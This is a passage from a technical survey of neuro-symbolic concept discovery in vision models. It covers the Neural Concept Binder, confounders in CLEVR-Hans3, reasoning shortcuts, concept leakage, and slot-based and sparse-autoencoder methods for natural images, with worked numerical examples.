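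The merging rule can also remove information. If one symbol contains large gray objects and another contains large blue ones, the procedure would merge the two symbols because all the objects share the value "large", and lose the difference in colour. This is a particular risk in CLEVR, where some blocks mix colour with size.

The results differ on CLEVR-Easy, where GPT-4's descriptions led to only a few deletions, fewer than the simulated human made. With three or more examples, the share of problems solved changed by less than 2 percentage points.

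Stammer and colleagues published these results in 2024, and newer models describe images better. But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models are still less consistent than their accuracy on single questions suggests. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures. One question asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

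The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with questions about text. Recognising a single purple cube on a plain background should be easier than answering these questions, since Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one recent model had got wrong. But the deletion rule depends on the same kind of consistency across repeated tries and close variants.

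The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies cases where an image conflicts with what a model expects from language. For three open models, eight ways of asking for an object's colour all led to the same outcome in 81.7 per cent of cases on average. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was larger, agreement fell to about the level of chance. Stammer and colleagues' procedure asks about every symbol in the same way, which should avoid some of this variation.

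A more tolerant rule might help more than a better model. If the procedure kept a symbol when at least 20 of its 25 examples had a value in common, a model that was right 95 per cent of the time would keep a good symbol in more than 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent under the original rule. This rule would also keep some symbols with a few misplaced examples, but the user could delete those examples separately.

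### Turning position into "left" and "right"

Stammer and colleagues also tested whether a user could introduce symbols that the clustering had not found. HDBSCAN often divides position into many accidental groups, while a task may only require knowing whether an object is in the left or right half of the image. A simulated user who had already found the block for position either went through its existing symbols and merged them into "left" and "right", or replaced its entire table with vectors from selected examples of each side.

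In a hypothetical example, positions run from 0 to 10 and the middle of the image is at 5. Clustering has produced three symbols, with prototypes at 1, 4.5 and 8. The second symbol covers positions from 2.75 to 6.25, so it includes objects on both sides of the middle.

| Revision | Objects that get the wrong side |
|---|---|
| Merge the middle symbol into "left" | Those from 5 to 6.25 |
| Merge the middle symbol into "right" | Those from 2.75 to 5 |
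| Replace the table with examples at 2 and 4 for "left", 6 and 8 for "right" | None |

If objects are equally likely to be anywhere, even the better merge puts 12.5 per cent of them on the wrong side, because merging can join existing groups but cannot divide one. With new examples, the user can put the boundary where the task requires it, because the continuous blocks still contain each object's position.

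A classifier could recover left and right from the symbols after either kind of revision. Stammer and colleagues point out that replacing the table may also save work, because the user doesn't have to inspect every existing symbol. The user still has to choose examples of both sides, which amounts to labelling a few objects. The experiment was an illustration with only one trained model, so it shows that the revision is possible but not how reliably it works.

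## Do readable symbols make a model's decisions trustworthy?

A person can read a program that counts symbols and check each line. A neural classifier that takes the same symbols as input learns its own rule from examples, and that rule isn't readable just because the symbols are. To judge the classifier's decisions, a person has to find out which symbols it relied on, whether they are relevant to the task, and whether they mean what their names suggest.

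### The CLEVR-Hans3 dataset

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset for testing whether classifiers learn the intended rule. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. Each of its three classes has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. Two classes have a confounder, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

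| Class | Objects that define it | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The cube has any colour |
| 2 | Small sphere and small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | No confounder | No confounder |

A classifier that relies on a gray cube will score well on the validation images and badly on the test images, so the gap between the two scores shows how much the classifier depends on the confounders.

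A convolutional network trained on the pixels scored 99.6 per cent on the validation images and 70.3 per cent on the test images. The test score is about what it would get if it recognised class 1 only when the cube was gray. The cube is gray one time in eight, so the average over the three classes would fall to about 70 per cent.

A heat map marks the parts of an image that influenced the answer. It can't reveal this mistake because the cube's shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so it highlights the cube whichever one the network uses. When the researchers trained the network to focus its heat maps on the relevant objects, test accuracy rose only to 70.8 per cent.

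They then gave a classifier attributes instead of pixels. A slot attention network, trained with labels, predicted each object's attributes. A set transformer, a network that ignores the order of its inputs, then used these attributes to predict the class. "Gray" and "cube" could therefore appear separately in an explanation, and a user could reject one without the other. In the experiments, a program simulated the user.

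| Model | Validation (confounded) | Test (not confounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Pixels, corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Attributes | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Attributes, corrected explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The simulated user supplied the true class rules, so its feedback contained exactly what the classifier was supposed to learn. The remaining errors seem to come mostly from misread attributes, since accuracy was nearly perfect when the classifier received the true attributes.

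Stammer and colleagues also tested a much simpler correction, a single rule against using gray. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. If the overall figure is the average of the three classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. The classifier may have started putting too many images in class 1.

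### Replacing the labelled attributes with discovered symbols

*Neural Concept Binder* repeats this setup with symbols that the system found without labels. For each object, the set transformer receives a 1 for every symbol the object has and a 0 for every other symbol. It did about as well with these inputs as with attributes from a supervised slot attention network. Both versions were more than 95 per cent accurate, on the original classes and on simpler ones defined by a single object.

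In this comparison, the researchers tested the classifier on the original validation images, where class 1 cubes were gray, as they were in training. The score therefore shows that the symbols contain enough information for the task, but not that the classifier can avoid relying on a confounder.

To find out which symbols the classifier used, they applied integrated gradients, the method that produced the attribute explanations in the 2020 experiments. It starts from an input with no symbols, where every value is zero, and raises all of the object's symbols together from 0 to 1. At each point, it measures how quickly the score for the class would rise if one symbol rose slightly. The average of these slopes is that symbol's importance. For a classifier g, an input z and a starting point b, the importance of symbol j is

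(zⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(z − b))/∂zⱼ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the starting point to 1 at the full input.

Suppose the score for "large gray cube" is C4 × K5, so the classifier needs both gray and large. When both symbols equal α, the slope of the score with respect to each is also α. This slope averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1, so each symbol gets an importance of 0.5.

Now suppose the score is C4 + P6, capped at 1. Both symbols stand for gray, and either is enough to bring the score to 1. The slope for each is 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that, so each again gets 0.5. Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole path because the slope at the final input is zero, and using it alone would give neither symbol any credit.

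The two classifiers follow different rules but give the same importances. A list of important symbols therefore doesn't show whether the classifier needs all of them or only one. To find out, a user could remove one symbol at a time and see whether the answer changes.

### What the explanations revealed

The researchers discarded negative importances, summed the rest over all images of a class, and rescaled the sums within each block. They kept the symbols with a value above 0.25, which people then interpreted by looking at examples. The results come from one trained model and the classes defined by a single object.

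| True rule | Symbols the classifier used | Human interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | C4, H5, K5, O13, P6 | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | B4, D4, H1, I1, K1 | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | B1, C7, H4, O1, P2 | "A blue sphere" |

Each interpretation lacks one attribute of the true rule: shape in the first class, material in the second and size in the third. A classifier can still be highly accurate without these attributes because it only has to tell the three classes apart. If no other class tends to contain large gray objects, the classifier doesn't need to check whether such an object is a cube.

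The attributes missing from the explanation would matter if the images changed. If this explanation is right, the classifier would probably wrongly put a large gray sphere in the first class. The accuracy score doesn't reveal this, but a person who reads the explanation can predict the mistake and test for it. The test is necessary because the classifier might still use shape, with an importance just below the threshold of 0.25.

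*Neural Concept Binder* joins the symbols in each explanation with "and", but the importances don't show that the classifier needs all of them. Four of the five symbols for the first class cover gray objects, and the classifier may need only one or two of those four.

An explanation also can't show whether a feature is a confounder, so the user has to know which features should count. In this version of the task, gray is part of the true rule, so the classifier should use it. In the original CLEVR-Hans3, the rule requires a large cube of any colour, and the same explanation would reveal a mistake.

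### What happened when gray was a confounder

For the confounder experiment, the researchers kept the classes defined by a single object but changed the definition of the first class. Its large cubes were grey in the training and validation images but could be any colour in the test images. The classifier scored 99.22 per cent on the validation images and 79.29 per cent on the test set.

The drop probably came from the first class. If the classes are equally common and accuracy on the other two stayed at 99.22 per cent, accuracy on the first must have been

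3 × 79.29 − 2 × 99.22 ≈ 39 per cent.

Only about 12.5 per cent of the test cubes would be gray, so the classifier must have recognised some cubes of other colours. It relied heavily on gray but also used other symbols.

The symbols made it possible to name and remove the shortcut, though they did not prevent it. The researchers tried two repairs, both with simulated feedback.

**Penalising the explanation.** The user marks the symbols for gray as irrelevant, and the classifier trains again with an extra term in its loss. In simplified form, the loss is

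L = classification error + λ Σ aⱼeⱼ²,

where eⱼ is the importance of symbol j, aⱼ is 1 for a marked symbol and 0 for any other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the correction method from *Right for the Right Concept*, applied to discovered symbols.

The user sets the symbols for gray to zero in every input and retrains the classifier with its ordinary loss.

Both repairs raised accuracy on the test images, but setting the symbols to zero worked better. The penalty probably helped less because it competes with the classification error. Using gray still reduces the error on the training images, so the classifier may keep relying on it somewhat. Setting the symbols to zero removes that input and doesn't require adjusting λ.

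Either repair can fail if the user misses a symbol. For example, if the user finds only C4, the classifier can use H5, O13 and P6 instead. H5 also covers red objects, so removing it discards some information about red, while keeping it leaves some information about gray.

Even switching off every symbol for gray may not hide the colour completely. A blue object still has C7 in block C, but a gray one now has no symbol there, so the classifier could learn that an empty block C means gray. Giving every object the same symbol in that block would prevent this, but it would also remove the block's information about blue, which the classifier used for the third class.

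The experiment covered one trained model and one confounder that the researchers had planted, so it shows that the repairs can work but not how reliably. In practice, a user would first have to notice the confounder. Knab and colleagues point out that studies often simulate this kind of debugging, but few have tested whether people can do it with a model's explanations.

The repairs also correct only the classifier. Knab and colleagues describe an error in the encoder, which can learn a misleading feature, such as using grass to detect "outdoors". The explanation would be correct that the classifier used "outdoors", and a user who trusted the name would see nothing wrong. To find the error, the user would have to check the symbol on outdoor scenes without grass.

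### How wrong symbols can produce right answers

A model can follow a correct rule and give correct answers even though its symbols have the wrong meanings. DeepObjectLog, for example, reached correct sums from wrong digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains how such reasoning shortcuts arise when a network learns its symbols only from labels on the final answers.

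The main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the network confuses the two, the car still stops every time. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Even in the car, the explanations are wrong, because they report a red light where there is a pedestrian.

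A small example with CLEVR shapes shows how shortcuts arise. Suppose a cube is worth 1 point, a sphere 2 and a cylinder 3, and a network has to learn these values from images labelled only with the total. Every training image contains either a cube and a cylinder or two spheres, so the total is always 4. If the network gives all objects of the same shape the same value, there are 27 possible assignments, and three of them fit every label.

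| Assignment | Cube | Sphere | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Merged | 2 | 2 | 2 |

More images of the same two types would not help, because all three assignments would fit those too. Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts in this way. If g stands for the true symbols in an image, α for an assignment of learned symbols to true ones, and β for the rule that computes the answer, the number of shortcuts is

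(number of assignments α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) in every training image) − 1.

Here β is addition, and the count is 3 − 1 = 2. The number of possible assignments grows so fast with the number of symbols that the paper recommends a program that estimates the count for larger tasks.

Several known remedies would reduce the count in this example, but not all of them remove both shortcuts.

| Remedy | Swapped values | Merged values |
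|---|---|---|
| Require the network to redraw each shape from its value | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Encourage the network to use all values equally often | Still possible | Discouraged |
| Also label each image with the product of the values | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Add an image of two cubes, labelled 2 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Label one cube with its value | Ruled out | Ruled out |

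The remedies that need no extra labels, redrawing and equal use, do not remove the swap. A second task helps only if it distinguishes between the remaining assignments. Using another set of training examples, Marconato and colleagues show that training a model to predict the product of two digits as well as their sum removes every shortcut, while training it to predict the sum and which digit is larger leaves one.

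Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but it can take a lot of work, and a flexible network may still make mistakes on combinations that nobody labelled. Another version needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network classifies new objects by their distance from the average of these examples. In the tests that Marconato and colleagues review, both methods removed all the shortcuts on digit sums and on Kandinsky, a logic task with simple geometric shapes, but neither removed all of them on a driving task with real images.

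Processing each object separately is another remedy, because it stops a network from attributing one object's properties to another. People can sometimes also add a rule, such as that red and green lights are never on together, but not when the existing rule is complete, as it is for addition.

Even if shortcuts remain, a method called bears can help identify which symbols are doubtful. It trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and pushes them toward different solutions. In the example with points, the networks would all assign 2 to a sphere but assign different values to cubes and cylinders. A user would then know to distrust the symbols for cubes and cylinders and to label those objects first.

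### How far the problem applies to discovered symbols

The Neural Concept Binder avoids one cause of reasoning shortcuts because its encoder and clustering don't use labels from the later task. It also uses two of the remedies, separating objects and learning by reconstructing the image.

A swap is harmless in this system as long as people look at examples before naming the symbols. If the identifiers for cubes and cylinders had been swapped, people would have given them the opposite names. The car is different because its programmers named the symbols in advance and assumed that the network would learn the intended meanings.

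Merged values are still a problem. Marconato and colleagues explain that naming symbols afterwards works only if the model has kept the true concepts separate. H5 merges red and gray, so naming it can't distinguish them. To do that, a user has to combine H5 with other symbols or split it by adding new examples to the table.

Training on the final answers could also bring the original problem back. *Neural Concept Binder* suggests that labels from a later task might improve the encoder. But an encoder trained on those labels could learn to merge objects that the task treats alike, and the names people had already chosen might no longer fit.

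### Information that a symbol's name leaves out

Leakage, where a code carries more information than its name suggests, can make an explanation misleading even when the name is accurate. Suppose symbol 9 covers purple objects on the left, symbol 10 covers purple objects on the right, and someone names both "purple". A classifier can then use the two symbols to distinguish left from right, although only colour appears in its explanation.

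Discrete symbols limit how much information can leak. A block with 50 symbols can distinguish at most 50 cases, or about 5.6 bits (log₂ 50), while a block of 128 continuous numbers can hold far more.

But 16 blocks of 50 symbols can together carry about 90 bits, while the 96 combinations of shape, colour, size and material in CLEVR require only 6.6, which leaves plenty of room for position and other details. Training also encourages the encoder to record these details, because reconstructing the image requires them.

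Discrete symbols do make leakage easier to find. To check whether a colour block leaks size, a user could take only gray objects and try to predict their size from their symbols in that block. If the predictions are better than guessing, the block contains information about size. Merging the symbols responsible removes the leak if no other block carries the same information.

Knab and colleagues add that when a concept layer and a classifier train together, the concept scores can adapt to carry any information that helps the classifier. Leakage is also more likely when the vocabulary lacks a concept that the task needs. The Neural Concept Binder fixes its symbols before the classifier trains, so training the classifier can't add information to them, but the classifier can still use any extra information they already contain. There is no standard test for leakage yet.

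### Correcting a single decision

A user may also want to correct one decision without changing the whole model, as in the earlier example of setting the score for "bed" to zero in the living-room photograph. This is called an intervention. Knab and colleagues identify several reasons interventions can fail.

One problem is that zero is ambiguous. A score of zero for "outdoors" can mean that the scene is indoors, that there is little evidence either way, or that nobody knows. The classifier treats all three alike. Switching off C4 creates the same problem, because the classifier receives the same input whether the object has another colour or its colour is hidden.

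Concepts also depend on one another. If the Neural Concept Binder mistakes a blue object for a gray one and the user replaces only C4 with C7, the symbols H5, O13 and P6 may still indicate gray. The classifier then receives a combination that may not have appeared in its training data. Some bottleneck models learn how concepts vary together and update the related ones automatically, but how far such changes should spread remains an open question.

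Most of these models learn correlations, so changing a symbol doesn't necessarily show what would happen if the object itself changed. If a classifier has learned that gray goes with class 1, changing a gray cube's colour symbol changes the classifier's answer, although painting the cube would not change its true class. The change in answer shows what the classifier depends on, but a user could mistake this for a fact about the task.

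Checking every image by hand would take too long, so some of the systems that Knab and colleagues describe select the concepts most in need of review, or store a correction and apply it to similar images. Reusing corrections saves work but also repeats any mistake the user makes.

### Tampering with the table

Anyone who can edit the retrieval corpus can also damage it. *Neural Concept Binder* acknowledges that a malicious user could make the symbols incorrect. It argues that people can detect and limit such changes by inspecting the symbols, but it doesn't test an attack or a defence.

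If an attacker swapped the symbols for cubes and spheres, the examples of each would immediately look wrong. A smaller change could be much harder to see. In the earlier table of one-number blocks, B has a vector at 2 and C has one at 5, so the boundary between them is at 3.5. An attacker who adds a vector for C at 3.4 moves the boundary to 2.7. Blocks between 2.7 and 3.5 change from B to C, while every original vector and all other blocks keep their symbols.

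Someone who looked at a few typical examples of B and C would probably miss this. Comparing the table with a trusted copy would immediately reveal the added row, and a log of edits could show who added it. The user could also keep a fixed set of images and check which of their symbols change after each edit, but this works only if some of the images fall in the affected range.

These checks are simpler than searching a neural network's weights for a harmful change, because each row of the table has a definite effect that a person can examine. But they protect only the table. Someone could alter the encoder to assign different symbols to objects without changing any row, so the user would also have to compare the encoder's weights with a trusted copy.

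## Does the method work on natural images?

Stammer and colleagues tested the Neural Concept Binder only on variants of CLEVR, so there is no direct evidence that it works on photographs. They also warn that poor slots produce poor symbols, because the clustering can only sort the vectors the encoder supplies. According to *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), earlier bottleneck models that represented separate objects used only synthetic images.

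### What photographs change

SysBinder uses the same number of slots for every image, but the number of objects in photographs varies widely, and it isn't always clear what counts as one object. A person wearing a hat could count as one object or two. If there are too many slots, an object may be split across several of them, and if there are too few, one slot may cover several objects. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph in which a single slot covers two people and part of a boat.

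Both errors carry over to the symbols. If two slots each cover half of a dog, a program that counts dogs may count two. If two people share a slot, the slot's colour block may mix one person's red shirt with the other's blue one. As with unfamiliar objects, the lookup would not flag either error.

Attributes are harder to define too. Every CLEVR object has a shape, a colour, a size and a material, so every slot can have the same blocks. In a photograph, fur length applies to a dog but not to a bottle. With a fixed set of blocks, the network might use one block for fur length in dogs and for something unrelated in bottles, so the same symbol could mean different things for different objects. Many attributes, such as lighting, are also continuous, so HDBSCAN may find only accidental groups, as it did with position.

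The Neural Concept Binder's rule of keeping the slot with the highest attention value may also fail on photographs, because that slot could just as easily contain background, such as sky or grass, as an object.

### Better slots for natural images

A network trained to reconstruct pixels has to reproduce details such as blades of grass, even when they don't help separate a dog from the lawn. DINOSAUR, a slot model from 2023, reconstructs features instead. A pretrained network called DINO turns each patch of the image into a vector, and the decoder learns to reproduce these vectors from the slots. Patches of the same dog tend to have similar vectors, so one slot can describe them all. DINO was trained without labels, so DINOSAUR needs none, but it depends on a large amount of earlier training.

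Other models, including Slot Diffusion, use the slots to guide a noise-removing diffusion decoder. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) adapts a pretrained image generator for this purpose. Such generators take text as guidance, so Akan adds small modules that let them take slots. A separate vector, the register token, records the background and style so the slots can describe objects.

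The table gives the mean best overlap (mBO) that Chatzisavvas and colleagues report, in per cent. For each true object, the overlap is the area it shares with the best-fitting predicted region, divided by the area the two cover together. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain photographs, while the MOVi-C scenes are synthetic.

| Model | VOC | COCO | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 24.6 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
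| SLATE | 35.9 | 29.1 | 39.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 32.3 | 42.4 |
| DINOSAUR with slot merging | 47.8 | 32.9 | 48.4 |
| SPOT | 48.3 | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| SPOT with slot merging | 49.4 | 34.8 | 49.5 |
| GLASS (diffusion decoder) | 58.9 | 40.8 | – |
| GLASS with slot merging | – | 41.8 | – |

SPOT trains a second slot model on the masks produced by a first. SysBinder shares SLATE's decoder, so SLATE's scores give a rough idea of how SysBinder's slots might do on photographs. Newer models do much better, but even a score of 41.8 per cent is a loose fit. At that score, a region and an object of equal area overlap on only about 59 per cent of that area.

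Slot merging tries to repair objects that several slots have divided between them. Chatzisavvas and colleagues measure how much two slots overlap from their shares of each image patch, p and q:

overlap = Σ pq / Σ (p + q − pq).

Suppose one slot has shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 in three patches of a dog, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The products add up to 0.39 and the denominator is 2.0 − 0.39 = 1.61, so the overlap is 0.24. This is fairly high, because the maximum is only 1/3. The shares in a patch can't add up to more than one, so two slots reach the maximum when they split every patch equally.

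If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the method replaces both slots with their average, weighted by total share. The total shares here are 1.2 and 0.8, so the new slot is 60 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second. The method then recomputes the overlaps and repeats the merging until no pair's overlap exceeds the threshold. It sets the threshold from the distribution of overlaps in the training images.

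Merging redundant slots raised DINOSAUR's VOC score from 44.0 to 46.0 per cent without retraining, and to 47.8 per cent when the network was also trained with merging. Having fewer slots doesn't alone explain the gain. When the researchers dropped the redundant slots instead of merging them, a version of the score that counts all objects of a category together stayed at about 51 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with merging.

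On COCO, merging helped DINOSAUR only slightly and didn't help SPOT. The model began with eight slots and merged fewer than one pair per image on average, so split objects were probably not the main problem. COCO photographs contain an average of about 7.7 objects, which leaves few slots for the background, and merging can't separate objects that already share a slot. DINO's features make objects harder to separate because they mainly reflect what kind of thing a patch shows. Two dogs side by side have similar features and may end up in one slot.

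A well-placed slot could still leave out useful information. Chatzisavvas and colleagues trained small classifiers on DINOSAUR's slots. The classifiers predicted the object's category correctly 74 per cent of the time on VOC, and 77 per cent with merging. But the slots explained only about a quarter of the variation in the objects' positions. The researchers did not test attributes such as colour.

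None of these models divides its slots into blocks, so their results don't show whether separate attributes can be found in photographs. The weak evidence for LinSlot's assumptions on MOVi-C suggests that finding them will be difficult.

### Taking objects and concepts from pretrained models

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* presents a model for photographs, OCB, that uses neither slots nor clustering. It works in four steps:

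1. **Find objects.** A pretrained detector draws boxes around possible objects and rates its certainty about each. OCB discards uncertain boxes and those that are very small or nearly as large as the image. When two boxes overlap by more than half, it keeps the more certain one. It then keeps at most k boxes.
2. **Score concepts.** OCB crops each box and enlarges it to the size of a full image. A method called SpLiCE then uses CLIP to describe each crop, and the whole image, as a weighted combination of a few words.
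3. **Combine the scores.** The number of objects varies, but the classifier needs an input of fixed length. OCB can take the maximum score for each concept, add the scores up, count how many are above zero, or use both the sum and the count. It can also keep all the scores in one long list, with zeros for missing objects.
4. **Predict the answer.** A linear layer computes a weighted sum of the combined scores for each class. This is the only part that OCB trains.

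In one photograph, SpLiCE found "pelican" in the whole image, and the crops revealed that there were two. With made-up scores, the combinations would look like this:

| Concept | Whole image | Crop 1 | Crop 2 | Maximum | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Water | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The count for "pelican" is 3 because it includes the whole image. The maximum, sum and count also don't record which object a concept came from. The long list keeps this information, but it grows with each object and usually gave slightly lower accuracy than the maximum or the sum.

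The researchers compared OCB with a bottleneck model that applies SpLiCE only to the whole image. OCB's crops give it more concepts, so the researchers also tested a version of this baseline that could use about as many concepts as OCB.

| Model | VOC | COCO, broad categories | COCO, specific categories | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.4 | 84.7 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
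| Whole image, more concepts | 82.9 | 86.3 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 87.3 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 68.8 |

The first three columns show mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks the images that contain a category above those that don't. The last two show accuracy. The gain is smallest on SUN397, where the task is to identify the type of scene, such as a desert or a mountain, and largest on COCOLogic.

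COCOLogic is a dataset of COCO photographs for testing rules about objects. It has ten classes. "Empty Seat" requires a couch or chair and no person, "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird, and "Leash vs Licence" requires a dog or a car but not both. The dataset leaves out images that fit more than one class or none.

OCB's last step is a linear layer, which is readable but can't exactly represent a rule like "a dog or a car but not both" from the presence of dogs and cars alone. Suppose the layer adds a weight d for a dog, a weight c for a car and a constant b, and chooses the class when the total is positive. Accepting a dog alone and a car alone requires d + b > 0 and c + b > 0, so d + c + 2b must be positive. But rejecting images with neither or both requires b ≤ 0 and d + c + b ≤ 0, so d + c + 2b can't be positive.

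A classifier can do well on "Leash vs Licence" largely by recognising dogs, because the dataset leaves out images that contain a car and no other vehicle. Those images also fit the class "Odd Ride Out", which requires exactly one category out of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus.

The classes also differ greatly in size. "Occupied Interior" has 8,252 images and "Animal Meets Traffic" has 24. The five smallest classes make up 2.3 per cent of the total, so if the published score is ordinary accuracy over all images, it barely reflects performance on them.

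OCB's advantage on COCOLogic depends heavily on its detector. Mask R-CNN was trained on human-labelled COCO images, and the COCOLogic rules use the same object categories. With SAM, a general segmentation model, OCB's lead over the larger baseline shrinks from 8.8 to 2.4 points. Even with Mask R-CNN, OCB did no better than that baseline when it used seven boxes and the counting method, reaching 59.8 per cent accuracy. Using more than three boxes also lowered the best result, probably because false or repeated detections interfere with rules about counts or missing objects.

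OCB works on photographs because it uses a detector to determine what counts as an object and takes its concepts from a list of words that CLIP already connects with images, rather than discovering both from scratch. Users don't have to interpret unlabeled symbols, but the model can't find concepts that aren't on the list. The words assigned to an object can also be wrong, especially when the object is small, because enlarged crops sometimes give unreliable concepts.

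### Finding concepts without slots

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another way to find concepts in photographs. They start from the vectors that a pretrained network computes, for instance one for each image patch. An SAE learns a large set of directions and describes each vector x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where most of the weights z are zero.

Each direction d is a possible concept, and a person can inspect it by looking at the patches where its weight is high. Rao and colleagues used this kind of network to find the features they then named. SAEs don't need slots or labels, but they don't group patches into objects. If a direction responds to rabbit ears in four patches, you can't tell from the SAE whether the ears belong to one rabbit or two.

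A single direction may also capture only part of an attribute. Suppose a network stores hue as a point on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. A direction that points towards red gives a weight of 1 for red, 0.5 for yellow, and negative weights for green and blue, which a standard SAE sets to zero. The direction therefore detects reddish colours, and the SAE needs several more directions to cover the circle. Its output doesn't show that these directions all belong to the same attribute.

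Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling, because each direction covers one piece of a continuous shape. In a language model and artificial data, they found that SAEs often use more directions than they need, with several responding to the same values. People who inspect the directions one at a time may see only fragments of the shape. Many different tilings work equally well, which could explain why retrained SAEs often learn different features.

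*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the directions into blocks. Its block-sparse featurizers give each block several weights, which can be negative, and keep only the k blocks with the longest weight vectors. In the colour example, two directions at right angles can form one block. Its weight vector has length 1 for every hue, which shows that colour is present, and the vector's angle shows which colour it is.

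Recording which concepts are active also takes fewer bits with blocks. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of 1,000 blocks, so recording the choice takes 78 bits. Recording a choice of 30 from 3,000 separate directions takes 239 bits. But blocks are less flexible because the directions in each block switch on together, so Fel and colleagues compared the total number of bits needed to describe vectors from the vision model DINOv3 to the same accuracy. Blocks needed fewer bits than separate directions, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. Even blocks with room for 16 directions used only about three on average.

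In a test with known artificial shapes, the three versions of the method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. In InceptionV1, an older vision network, one block covered curves of every orientation, whereas earlier studies had found many separate neurons and SAE directions, each responding to a narrow range of angles.

The method also found a block in DINOv3 that varied with how brightly the sun lit an object. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit and a teapot, with the sun in different positions, and the pattern held for all of them. Brightness is continuous, so it would be hard to divide into symbols. But the researchers identified the block by comparing all the blocks with the known lighting, so a user without that information would have had to recognise it by inspection.

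These blocks resemble SysBinder's, since both use several numbers for one attribute. But every SysBinder slot uses all its blocks, while a block-sparse featurizer activates only a few. Sparse activation suits attributes such as fur length, which only some objects have. Gandhi and colleagues object that it doesn't fit their own model of images, in which every object has a value for every attribute. Their model fits colour and size better than fur length.

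Grouping directions doesn't fully stop the method from splitting concepts. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) propose a different rule for choosing the active blocks and report that it significantly reduces splitting. They also allow blocks of different sizes. Both versions leave the values within a block continuous, so a user would still have to cluster them to obtain symbols.

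### Are slots still needed?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. The best slot model in their comparison reached an mBO of 44 per cent on MOVi-C and 30 per cent on MOVi-E, which has more objects per scene. SAM reached 74 and 70 per cent without training on either dataset. HQES, a segmentation model trained on only 151,000 images, reached 65 and 64 per cent. However, the segmentation models learned from example masks, which slot models do not use. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to avoid masks when they are available.

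They then tested whether separating objects helps classify images with misleading backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each object, replaces the rest of the image with gray and passes the result to CLIP. To decide which object to classify, one version chooses the object about which a group of classifiers is most certain. The other chooses the object that gives the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing that label. The table shows accuracy in per cent with masks from HQES. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this is the accuracy on the hardest group of images.

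| Dataset | Whole image | Object chosen by certainty | Object chosen using the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

The paper's near-perfect headline results come from the last column. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that this version measures mask quality and isn't a practical method. Without the correct label, removing the background still helped on three of the datasets but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9. HQES masks matched or beat the slot model's masks on all four datasets with either way of choosing the mask.

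In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to slots. They trained transformers to answer questions about images, then tested them on objects with new combinations of familiar attributes. One group received the 256 patch vectors that DINOv2 computes for each image. The other received seven slots from a version of DINOSAUR trained to reconstruct those vectors. The slots contain 1,792 numbers in total, compared with 98,304 for the patches.

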